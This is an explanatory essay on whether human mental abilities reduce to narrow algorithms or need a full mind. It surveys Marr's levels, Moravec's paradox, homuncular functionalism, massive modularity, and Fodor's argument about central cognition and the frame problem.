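# Can human mental abilities be reduced to specialised algorithms without a full mind?

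## What it means for a mental ability to need only a narrow algorithm

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person, and nobody thinks it has a mind. It follows a fixed procedure for a few operations on numbers and can do nothing else. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about how many other human abilities can be performed this way. Recognising faces, translating letters, playing chess, driving through traffic and proving theorems might each need only a narrow procedure, or might need something closer to a whole person, who knows about many things and can use any of that knowledge.

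Even arithmetic was once a less clear case. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that the first electronic computers were called "giant brains", and gives two reasons why that impression faded. The machines were stupid at everything else, and people do long sums so laboriously on paper that the small mechanical steps are easy to see. If he is right about the second reason, some abilities may seem to need a mind mainly because we can't see their steps.

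A faculty is a broad mental ability, such as vision, language, memory or reasoning. A task is a specific job with a standard of success, such as winning at chess or translating a page. An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that turns an input into an output without requiring judgement. A programmer may write the steps, or a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) may acquire them through training on examples. Training matters because people cannot describe how they do many of the things they do best. The robotics company Physical Intelligence gives this as the reason nobody can simply write a program for holding a pencil or picking up a knife.

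A specialised system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general system handles many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each.

### Marr's three levels

Two systems can do the same task by quite different means. The usual way of making this precise comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) asked what it takes to understand a supermarket cash register, and answered at three levels.

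Marr's most abstract level covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds, which means it takes a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. Marr derives the choice of addition from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order in which goods reach the cashier nor paying for them in two separate piles should change the total. Buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer's net spending at zero. On Marr's account these conditions define addition, so even a fast register would be doing the wrong job if it multiplied the prices.

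The middle level covers the procedure, which depends on how the system writes its numbers. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. To add 15 to 37 in ordinary numerals, one adds the right-hand digits, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 52. In Roman numerals, one can pool the symbols of XXXVII and XV, then trade two Vs for an X and five Xs for an L to get LII, without using columns or carrying digits. Even a single notation usually allows more than one method. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, points out that people doing long division guess each digit of the answer from a rough sense of proportion, while mechanical calculators, which cannot guess, subtract repeatedly.

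Hardware is the lowest level. A child who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the cash register, with neurons in place of transistors. Marr's other example is a tic-tac-toe machine that never loses. Its builders made it from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, but it follows a standard algorithm that many people have programmed on ordinary computers.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn that Marr's levels are commonly misread as describing the relation between a whole and its parts, when they are three ways of analysing one system. Explaining an ability as the organised work of simpler parts, or decomposition, is a separate task. Bechtel and Shagrir also stress the "why" question in Marr's top level, which one can answer only by looking outside the mechanism. Their example is a brainstem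 circuit that converts signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The circuit integrates, and integration is the right operation because of how velocity and position are related in the moving eye. People can state what makes an operation right for eye movements and shopping bills, but nobody has a comparable list of conditions for a good conversation. This is probably one reason why the argument about language has been much harder to settle than the argument about arithmetic.

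Two systems can do the same task by different methods, so correct answers alone are weak evidence of how a system works. Errors are better evidence because, as Marr observed, different algorithms fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information. People judge depth by matching the images from their two eyes. Marr and a colleague, Tomaso Poggio, devised two algorithms for this matching, both based on the same theory of the task. Experiments on human perception counted against the first as the brain's method and suggested that the second was roughly right.

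### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that human abilities reduce to specialised algorithms can mean at least three things:

1. Each task that a person can do has some narrow solution (the task claim).
2. A collection of narrow solutions would cover everything a person can do (the collection claim).
3. People's own abilities work this way (the human claim).

The calculator supports the task claim for a handful of tasks but gives almost no support to the human claim. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, notes that computers do arithmetic with as few components and switching operations as possible, whereas a person doing a sum uses tens of billions of neurons in the vision and motor systems to process about one digit a second. The person and the machine agree at Marr's top level, but that is no reason to expect the brain to contain a small adding circuit.

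The task claim also does not imply the collection claim. Suppose one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". For every yes-or-no question, one of them gives the correct answer, but the pair is useless because anyone who can pick the right program must already know the answer. In this extreme case, choosing the program is the whole task. Real solvers do more of the task themselves, but something must still choose between them.

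A more useful collection might hold a translator, an adding program, a face recogniser and a chess program. Suppose a man has a letter in French from his grandmother and wants to know how much she owes the baker and whether she seems all right. The translator can translate the letter. Something then has to identify which figures are debts to the baker, pass only those to the adding program, and recognise that she may not be all right if she bought forty loaves last week. Whoever assembled the collection didn't anticipate these tasks. They could add a solver for letters about bakers, but it wouldn't help with the next letter if that was about something else.

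Makers of industrial robots met a version of this problem. Moravec reports that some of their robots ran faultlessly for years after engineers found and fixed the failures one at a time. But the robots were this reliable only on prearranged routes, and a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could still disrupt them.

None of this refutes the collection claim, but the claim needs its own argument, including an account of what chooses among the specialised solvers and what happens when a new task appears. Programmers need not list every case in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recalls a 2013 prediction by Frey and Osborne that computerisation would depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. Systems that learn from data proved that prediction wrong. But if the part that chooses must itself be a general system, the specialised solvers explain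 much less than they seemed to.

The reverse inference is safer. If people are collections of specialised parts, plus whatever joins those parts, then some such collection can do what people do.

### Three readings of "full mind"

The opposing view is that some tasks need a full mind, but "full mind" is no clearer than "reduce". It might only mean broad competence, or doing well at nearly everything people do. Moravec thinks that would be enough. He judges whether a machine has a mind by what it does, whatever it is made of, so he thinks it will be obvious that machines have minds once they can converse as intelligently as any human on any subject. But it is hard to say how broad the competence must be. Katja Grace, introducing the *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, asked whether a "human-level" machine has to be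 good at everything employers pay for, only mental tasks, or even daydreaming. She also noted that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be far better than people at many of them.

A second reading requires beliefs that affect one another. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed may change their mind about when a parcel will arrive, who should collect the children and whether the mayor deserves another term. The philosopher Jerry Fodor classed this kind of thinking as "central cognition", the forming of beliefs and plans, which can draw on anything a person knows. A collection of solvers might be competent at every task and still lack this kind of thinking, if what it learned in one task never affected its answers in another.

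A third possible requirement for a full mind is understanding or awareness, meaning that the system grasps what its symbols mean or has experiences. Moravec describes critics who see computers excel at rote work but fail at comprehension, and conclude that computation lacks some principle that human minds have. He does not share this conclusion. This dispute differs from the other two because it is unclear whether any performance, however broad, could settle it. The calculator has no connected beliefs or competence beyond arithmetic, and few people would credit it with awareness, which makes it an easy case.

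### AI-complete problems

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it seems to amount to solving intelligence as a whole. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete" in the mathematics of computation, according to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all.

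The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives two examples of *AI-complete* problems: building a system that sees as well as a human, and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. The entry says these problems "may appear to be modular", but that every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The sentence appeared in the Jargon File in 1993 and again in 2003, with only the year changed. Others applied the label to machine translation, driving and coping with unexpected events, and Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar guess about chess in 1979.

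The label "AI-complete" does not rest on a proof. Complexity theorists prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to convert a known NP-complete problem into it. Nobody has shown how to convert theorem proving or face recognition into the problem of translating French, and many of the problems called AI-complete lack the formal statement a proof would need. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed defining a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be converted into it efficiently. In practice, LessWrong notes, people mostly use the term to convey a kind of difficulty.

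The Jargon File's two examples are also faculties, while the successes since then have mostly been at tasks. Vision shows how much the two can differ. In the 1970s David Waltz catalogued the ways edges can physically meet in a scene of flat-sided blocks, and a program using the catalogue could interpret line drawings of such scenes very well. Researchers hoped to extend the solution to richer scenes, but Marr records that this failed. Around 2012 neural networks became much better at recognising objects in photographs. They were specialised systems, so object recognition, at least, did not need a full mind, but seeing as well as a human involves much more than recognising objects. Translation is harder to judge, because the language models that now translate well are general systems, so their success is compatible with either side's view.

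### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is a recent trick that feels hard only because people are not yet good at it. Moravec later pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, already under water in 1998, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks.

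Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a refined version of the paradox. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but until the 2010s they could not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph. Erdil argues that the skills hardest for machines are those that evolved long ago and have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction ever since. Age alone is not enough, because basic communication is also old, yet computers far outdo people at exchanging data. People differ little in skills that meet both conditions, and they mistake this lack of variation for easiness. Erdil therefore suggests a rough forecasting rule that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task. He acknowledges that this is speculative.

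By Erdil's figures, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain a finished algorithm for each skill. It could only have specified a general layout, some instincts and a way of learning. The adult brain could still have specialised parts, but learning would have to fill in most of their detail.

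In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) rejects the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it and that the apparent pattern comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers take little interest in either kind, and once these are left out, the remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Narayanan thinks a better predictor is whether the domain is closed, with fully specified rules as in chess, or open, as in law. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities beneath it. If he is right, reasoning would be a poor candidate for a narrow algorithm, however well programs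 do at board games.

The sampling objection seems right, and it refutes the strong form of the paradox, the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It does not refute the weaker claim that how hard a person finds a task is a poor guide to what a machine would need to do it.

Robots are now the usual evidence for the paradox, and they fit Narayanan's distinction at least as well. Fortune (2025) reported that conference speakers cited Moravec to explain why humanoid robots can do backflips but struggle with stairs or a glass of water. A backflip is as much a feat of movement as climbing stairs, but a robot can rehearse it as one fixed routine on a flat floor, while stairs and glasses vary. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two leading roboticists whether their flagship humanoids could manage any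 set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was totally solved either.

Part of the trouble is physical, because current training mostly teaches robots where to put their limbs and much less about how hard to push. Engineers have known for more than 40 years how to make a robot arm write on a whiteboard without crushing the pen. They program the arm to act as if it were on a spring, soft towards the board and stiff along it. According to Quanta Magazine, this classical method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task. It works well for factory robots with set jobs, but engineers could not generalise it to a robot that has to open whatever door it comes to.

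## The argument that abilities break down into simple mechanical parts

Since about 1960, several philosophers and psychologists have argued that explaining a mental ability means finding the steps that produce it, and that these steps must be broken down until each is simple enough for a machine to carry out. A robot may fail to open an unfamiliar door because nobody has found the right steps yet, so its failure does not show that opening doors takes a mind.

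### Replacing the little man with a team

We cannot explain sight by saying that the eyes send an image to the brain, where something looks at it, because whatever looks at the image must itself be able to see. Philosophers call this imagined viewer a homunculus, or little man. If he sees by means of a smaller man inside his head, the explanation never ends.

The psychologist Fred Attneave, quoted in Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), replied that this regress follows only if the homunculus has to do everything. He would allow a series of homunculi, one inside another, provided that each did something the next smaller one did not. Each would then have less to do than the one around it, and the series could stop.

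In 1968, Jerry Fodor gave the example of a little man who ties a person's shoes by following a rulebook. Fodor meant the rulebook to be the explanation of how the person ties shoes. In a passage included in a database of metaphors (University of Virginia, 2011), he describes the man as a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the instructions. He also admits that he knows of no correct theory that specifies those faculties.

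*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) presented breaking an ability down into simpler ones as a general method of explanation. Daniel Dennett's version, from his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, starts with a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first draws a flow chart of parts that evaluate, remember and discriminate. Each part still needs some intelligence, though less than the whole, so the programmer divides it again. Eventually the parts only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

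The philosopher William Lycan called this approach "homuncular functionalism". Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, gives it three conditions: the abilities of the parts must differ from the ability they explain, they must be simpler, and the division must continue until nothing mental is left.

Lycan's own illustration was a face recogniser. Johnson (2009) follows it down several levels in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*. A "viewpoint locator" identifies whether the face is in left profile, in right profile or facing forward. An analyser codes its features, a "librarian" compares the code with stored ones, and a "public relations officer" sends the matching name to the speech system. The analyser might consist of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that turns each square into a 0 or a 1.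 The scanner contains a light meter, which relies on light-sensitive chemicals.

Lycan made up these details, but Johnson objects instead to Lycan's treating the face recogniser as a physical thing made of smaller things, as a cell is made of molecules. Johnson thinks it is more like a "carrier of hereditary information", which describes what a stretch of DNA does rather than a larger object built out of DNA. If Johnson is right, a flow chart is an abstract description of what neurons do, and someone still has to find out which neurons, if any, do it. A good decomposition is therefore evidence that simple parts can do the job (the task claim), but much weaker evidence that people do it that way (the human claim).

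### Passing the salt

When someone at dinner says "Could you pass the salt?" and a guest passes it, the guest's response can first be broken down into smaller tasks. The guest has to recover the words from the sound, work out what the speaker wants, decide whether to do it, find the salt, and move it.

Recovering words from speech breaks down well into simple steps. One component can cut the sound into syllables, another can match the syllables to stored words, and a parser can group the words by the rules of English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor thought a parser could work from only the sound and a stored grammar. People who repeat speech while listening to it lag only about a quarter of a second behind, or roughly one syllable, so they can't be waiting for the end of the sentence.

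The matching component can be divided again. It might measure how loud the sound is at each pitch and compare the result with stored patterns. It would subtract each stored pattern from the measurements, add up the sizes of the differences, and keep the pattern with the smallest total. The parts that do this arithmetic are Dennett's adders and subtractors. Below them are cells in the inner ear that respond to vibration.

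The parts are not completely separate. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". They heard "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange. The component that matches sounds to words must therefore use some information about meaning, though a table of words that often occur together might be enough to provide this.

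Finding the salt is similar to what Lycan's face recogniser does. One component can find edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring points, and another can match those edges to stored shapes. Moving the salt is much harder to engineer, as the humanoid robots show, but the steps are still easy to list: set the joints, measure the force, compare it with the intended force and correct the error. None of these steps requires anything like the guest's intelligence.

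Working out what the speaker wants is harder to reduce to simple rules. Taken literally, "Could you pass the salt?" is a question about the guest's abilities. A rule that treats such questions as requests will work at most dinners, but it will fail if the speaker is a physiotherapist testing the guest's injured wrist. The guest must also decide whether to comply. Perhaps the speaker's doctor has forbidden salt, or the speaker is a four-year-old who has just tipped out the pepper. A programmer can add a rule for each case, but almost anything the guest knows might turn out to matter. A component that could judge whether passing the salt is sensible in the circumstances would need to be nearly as clever as the guest. Fodor concluded that modules could not do this kind of thinking, known as central cognition.

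Language models complicate the example. They can usually tell a request from a literal question, and their lowest-level operations are multiplication and addition, which are as mechanical as Dennett required. But no programmer drew the flow chart in between. The mechanical bottom level shows that a machine can do the task, but it doesn't explain the ability. In homuncular functionalism, that explanation was supposed to come from the levels above.

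### Whether the parts must be stupid

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, points out that other sciences are less strict. An animal may be able to digest its food because a parasite in its gut can digest it. This explains how that animal digests food but not what digestion is, since the parasite's ability still has to be explained. Similarly, Sober says, if surgeons found clever little men at work inside someone's head, the discovery would explain a great deal about how that person avoids walking into walls. It would not explain what seeing is, because an explanation of seeing itself has to break it down into parts simpler than the whole.

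Figdor goes further and denies that the parts have to be simpler at all. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody finds this circular, because vibration is familiar and we have equations for identifying cases of it. Figdor argues that psychology is acquiring such equations. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a mathematical model of learning by prediction and suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to whole animals. Two decades later other researchers used the model to simulate recorded patterns of neural activity. Another of Figdor's examples is a model of choosing between two options, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one of them.

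Figdor seems right that attributing the same ability to a lower level is not a fallacy. But these equations don't support the idea of an intelligent homunculus. If a group of neurons predicts in Sutton and Barto's sense, it is doing arithmetic, correcting a running estimate by the size of its error. When we ask whether an ability reduces to an algorithm, Figdor's approach gives a mechanical description sooner than Dennett's does.

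Nizami complains that Attneave and Dennett never showed that the series of homunculi ends. He argues that if one controller sits inside another, each must have the same responsibilities as the rest, so the responsibilities never shrink. This does not fit the salt example, where the parser has no responsibility for the hand. More fairly, he also complains that Attneave assumed the series would end. The argument that abilities break down into simple parts describes what a successful explanation would look like, but people still have to find one for each ability.

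Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, revises his 1978 account. He still thinks it is basically right but regrets the word "committee", which suggested an orderly bureaucracy. In a computer, every circuit gets the power it needs and a scheduler allocates processing time. But Dennett now thinks that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the successful ones gain influence over their networks. He concludes that he stopped dividing the mind into simpler parts at least one step too early. In a 2017 book, he placed the truly mindless parts inside the neuron, among its proteins.

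Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, think this change matters more than Dennett allows. Someone who keeps dividing an ability into simpler parts expects to arrive at neurons that act as simple switches, but real neurons can release chemicals that affect whole circuits and may carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. The levels found by dividing up an ability may therefore never match the levels found by working up from neurons. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the brain's structure to work out a flow chart of the ability, but a programmer could still build an organised system of simple parts that does the same task.

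### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made a separate argument that evolved minds in particular should consist of parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies per watch (100, then 10, then 1), but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

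Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Hora finishes a ten-part assembly without interruption about nine times in ten (0.99^10). Tempus must add all 1,000 parts without interruption, and by Simon's figure he succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts.

Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. This is about twice the correct figure, because he used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's article, gives the correct calculation. Adding the last part takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have assembled all the earlier parts. If S(k) is the average number of steps needed to complete k parts, then S(k) = (1 + S(k−1))/0.99, with S(0) = 0. Ten parts take about 10.6 steps, so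 Hora's 111 assemblies take about 1,174. Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps, or 1,973 times as many.

Simon argued that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. This still holds with the corrected figure, and he did not take the number itself seriously for biology. His argument is a good reason to expect levels of organisation in anything as complicated as a brain.

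Simon's watchmaker parable is a weaker reason to expect a separate part for each mental ability. Hora's subassemblies are stable because they don't fall apart when he puts them down. In evolution, an intermediate form is stable if creatures that have it survive and reproduce, so the whole brain of an ancestral fish would count. Simon's idea of a hierarchy is also broad enough to include a diamond, whose carbon atoms are all alike and do no specialised jobs.

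### Massive modularity

The boldest version of the claim about humans is that the whole mind is a collection of modules. Fodor had argued in 1983 for a more limited view, that perception and language are modular but central cognition is not. He listed nine typical features of a module, among them that it deals with a narrow subject matter, works fast and automatically, and can break down on its own. The most important was encapsulation, which the Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates. Two equal lines with differently pointed arrowheads look unequal even after the viewer has measured them, apparently because the visual system can't use what the viewer now knows.

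Evolutionary psychologists extended the idea to central cognition. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers" (quoted in Samuels, 1998, *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*). One would recognise faces, another would detect cheats, and so on. Their main argument is that human ancestors repeatedly had to solve the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection should have favoured them.

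Samuels replies that the specialisation could lie in what the mind knows. A general-purpose computer can run both a word processor and Tetris. Similarly, a general reasoning mechanism might draw on separate inborn bodies of knowledge about objects, plants and other people. Samuels calls this the library model. It would also solve the ancestral problems, so people's ability to solve them isn't evidence for modules over the library model.

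Tooby (2015) later made the stronger claim, in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes them stupid about others. If so, there is no master algorithm to discover, and intelligence grows only by bundling different "idiot savants". Tooby called it a delusion to expect more intelligence from just adding neurons or transistors. Language models have since become broadly capable, largely through more data and computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the iron law, unless training has produced specialised parts inside them.

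The philosopher Peter Carruthers has given the fullest defence of massive modularity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three of his arguments. One of them, the argument from design, is close to Simon's. Carruthers argues that complex living things evolve step by step, which requires parts that selection can alter one at a time, and that the mind, as a complex living thing, must therefore have such parts. But many traits do not vary separately. An animal cannot easily evolve a third lung, because the number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. There also seem to be limits on how far one brain area can grow without the others. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular design is not necessarily the best one, and that evolution may not have produced the best design.

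Carruthers also argues from animal minds. If they are massively modular and human minds are small extensions of them, then human minds are probably modular too. *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (Wilson 2008) is a commentary on this defence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of its objections. The first is that the evidence about animals mostly shows specialised ways of learning, which is less than Carruthers needs. The second is that a long series of small extensions might make a modular mind stop being modular, even if no single one would.

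According to the argument from tractability, each mental process must be cut off from at least some of a person's knowledge, because a process that had to check everything the person believes could not finish in a reasonable time. Samuels replies that a process can have access to everything without consulting everything. A reader with access to a whole library does not have to read every book before answering a question. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), Carruthers concedes that research on quick rules of thumb undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least as philosophers usually understand the term.

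This concession is one of several that have loosened the definition of "module". In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers already let central modules take beliefs as inputs and produce new beliefs, which Fodor's modules could not do. By 2006 he had dropped speed, inborn structure and encapsulation in Fodor's sense from the definition, and he went on to drop narrow subject matter and automatic operation. He still required that damage could affect a module separately and that the rest of the mind could not observe its inner workings. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban require even less, and count any mechanism with a specialised function as a module.

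Barrett and Kurzban's definition makes massive modularity much easier to believe, but it adds little to what Attneave and Dennett had already said, that the mind has many parts with different jobs. The philosopher Jonathan Egeland replies that most defenders still use a stricter definition, which requires a module to have a restricted subject matter. Villena suggests giving up massive modularity as a claim about what the mind is, and keeping it as a way to generate hypotheses to test.

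### Minsky's agents and Hanson's toolbox

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky was less interested in how isolated the parts were. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of many "agents", none of which has a mind. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder calls on other agents to choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks calls on others to find a block, get it and put it on top. Builder itself only switches other agents on and off, and the knowledge of how to build a tower lies in how the agents are connected. Agents can also conflict, as when the child would rather knock the tower down, so they are less orderly than the committee that Dennett described and later regretted. Minsky did not think that any single principle explained intelligence.

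The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, uses a similar picture to explain why human abilities are so general. He compares the brain to single-celled organisms, many of which make far more enzymes than they currently need. Making the surplus uses up resources, but it lets them adapt to new sources of food by combining enzymes in new ways. Hanson suggests that the brain likewise has an extra-large toolbox of mental modules that it can connect in many ways, with no grand design. Generality would then come from the number of modules and some simple method of searching for useful combinations.

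If Hanson is right, most of the mind's tools are idle during any one job. He guesses that for many jobs, one could cut away 50% to 90% of an "em", a hypothetical software copy of an individual human brain, before its performance suffered too much. This is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist, although engineers try something comparable when they cut a general model down to one task. It also supports narrow algorithms less than it first appears to, because a tenth of a human brain still contains billions of neurons, which on Hanson's account would belong to a large collection of different tools. The job would not need a full mind, but it might need much more than a simple algorithm.

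The search must also take little computation. A hundred tools can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which they are used. Hanson divides this search among evolution, individual learning and culture, so that most people inherit or copy combinations that others have already found. This helps with common tasks, such as passing the salt, but helps less when the four-year-old does something nobody has seen before.

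## The argument that joining the parts is the hard problem

Hanson's toolbox works only if the brain can find a useful combination of tools with little computation, and Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could explain how it does so. On his view, modules handle perception and language, and a different kind of process uses their output to form beliefs and plans. If he is right, a complete set of specialised parts would still leave out the part of the mind that most needs explaining.

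### Fodor's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out Fodor's 1983 argument step by step. In slightly shortened form, the premises are:

1. Central cognition is what forms beliefs.
2. Forming a belief can draw on anything the person knows (Fodor's word is "isotropic") and depends on properties of the person's beliefs taken as a whole (he calls this "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine).
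3. An encapsulated process, which cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind, can do neither of these things.
4. Modules are encapsulated.

It follows that central cognition is not modular.

Suppose Maria is planning to serve fish to friends tonight when she hears that the bridge has closed. Tom lives across the river, so he will be late, and the fish won't keep. She remembers that he could take the ferry, but also that there is a football match tonight, so the ferry will be full of supporters. She decides to make a stew instead. Her decision illustrates isotropy, because it depended on the football fixtures, which nobody designing a dinner planner would have thought to include. Fodor made the same point about science, where botany could constrain astronomy if someone found a way to connect them.

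At half past five Tom sends a message saying he has just driven over the bridge. Perhaps the radio is wrong, or Tom crossed just before the bridge closed, or he means a different bridge, or he is lying. Maria will probably prefer whichever explanation is simplest and changes her existing beliefs least. How much "Tom is lying" would change them can't be determined from the sentence alone, because it depends on everything else she believes about Tom, the radio and the bridge. This is what Fodor meant by "Quinean". In a 2000 book he argued that this is a problem for any computer, because a computer responds only to the parts of a symbol and how they are arranged, while the simplicity of a belief depends on the person's other beliefs.

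An encapsulated dinner planner with recipes, cooking times and a guest list might work very well once it had the information that Tom would be an hour late. But the hard part is working that out from a traffic report, and something else would have to do that first.

Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, objects that Fodor relies on an analogy with how scientists confirm theories and makes little use of studies of how people reason. Good reasoning may favour simple explanations, but this does not show that people's actual thinking is sensitive to their whole system of beliefs. Wilson also denies that computation is as local as Fodor says. A program that has "A" and "if A then B" will produce "B" only if the wider system contains a rule for doing so.

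Wilson's objection seems strong against the Quinean half of the argument. Maria could choose between her explanations by asking herself whether Tom usually tells the truth, without assessing her beliefs as a whole. Isotropy is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that the relevant fact could have come from anywhere among a person's beliefs. People do connect beliefs about unrelated subjects, even if they also miss many such connections.

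Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it, and he called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science". He thought that sciences succeed by isolating simple subsystems that behave on their own much as they do within the larger system, which is possible with modules but not with central cognition.

### The frame problem

The problem of finding what is relevant without checking everything is called the frame problem, a name that comes from a narrower puzzle in artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their difficulty with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. The rules are that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position.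 We would expect the object to end up blue and in the garden, but the logic proves only that it is in the garden, because neither rule establishes that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

The programmer therefore has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour, that painting it doesn't change its position, and so on. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians more or less solved this version of the problem in the 1990s, using forms of logic with a default rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence to the contrary.

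Philosophers were more interested in a wider problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated with a story in 1984. *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) retells it. A robot has to fetch an object from a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces all the consequences of an action before acting. It has just proved that the walls will stay the same colour, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers then build a third robot that ignores irrelevant consequences. It is still in the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes again.

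Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because it must still work out what is relevant, which depends on the job. When the robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is uncovered if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could list the relevant facts for each context, but the robot would still have to recognise which context it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that recognising a context requires a broader context, which the robot must also recognise, and so on without end.

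Facts may also matter only in combination. The ferry and the football match affect Maria's menu together, though neither would alone. A planner that tested every combination of 100 beliefs would face 2^100 of them, or about 10^30, since each belief is either in a combination or out of it. At a billion combinations a second, this would take about 40 trillion years, and each further belief would double the time.

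These numbers rule out checking every item, but a system can still find a particular one quickly. Shanahan and Baars point out that lookup time in a well-organised store grows only with the logarithm of the store's size, so about 30 comparisons can find one item among a billion. Search engines depend on similar techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that although a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", this does not explain how anyone could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look for.

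### Weaker modules and partial searches

Carruthers's looser definition of a module avoids Fodor's conclusion. Under this definition, a module can use some information from elsewhere in the mind, but not all of it. A dinner planner that could look up any of Maria's beliefs, but only 20 before each decision, might count as a module.

Fodor's argument does not apply to modules of this kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that central cognition might therefore be modular only in a sense that Fodor never denied. The weaker definition also does little to solve the frame problem, because the planner has to find the right 20 beliefs. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20 beliefs from 100, far too many to test.

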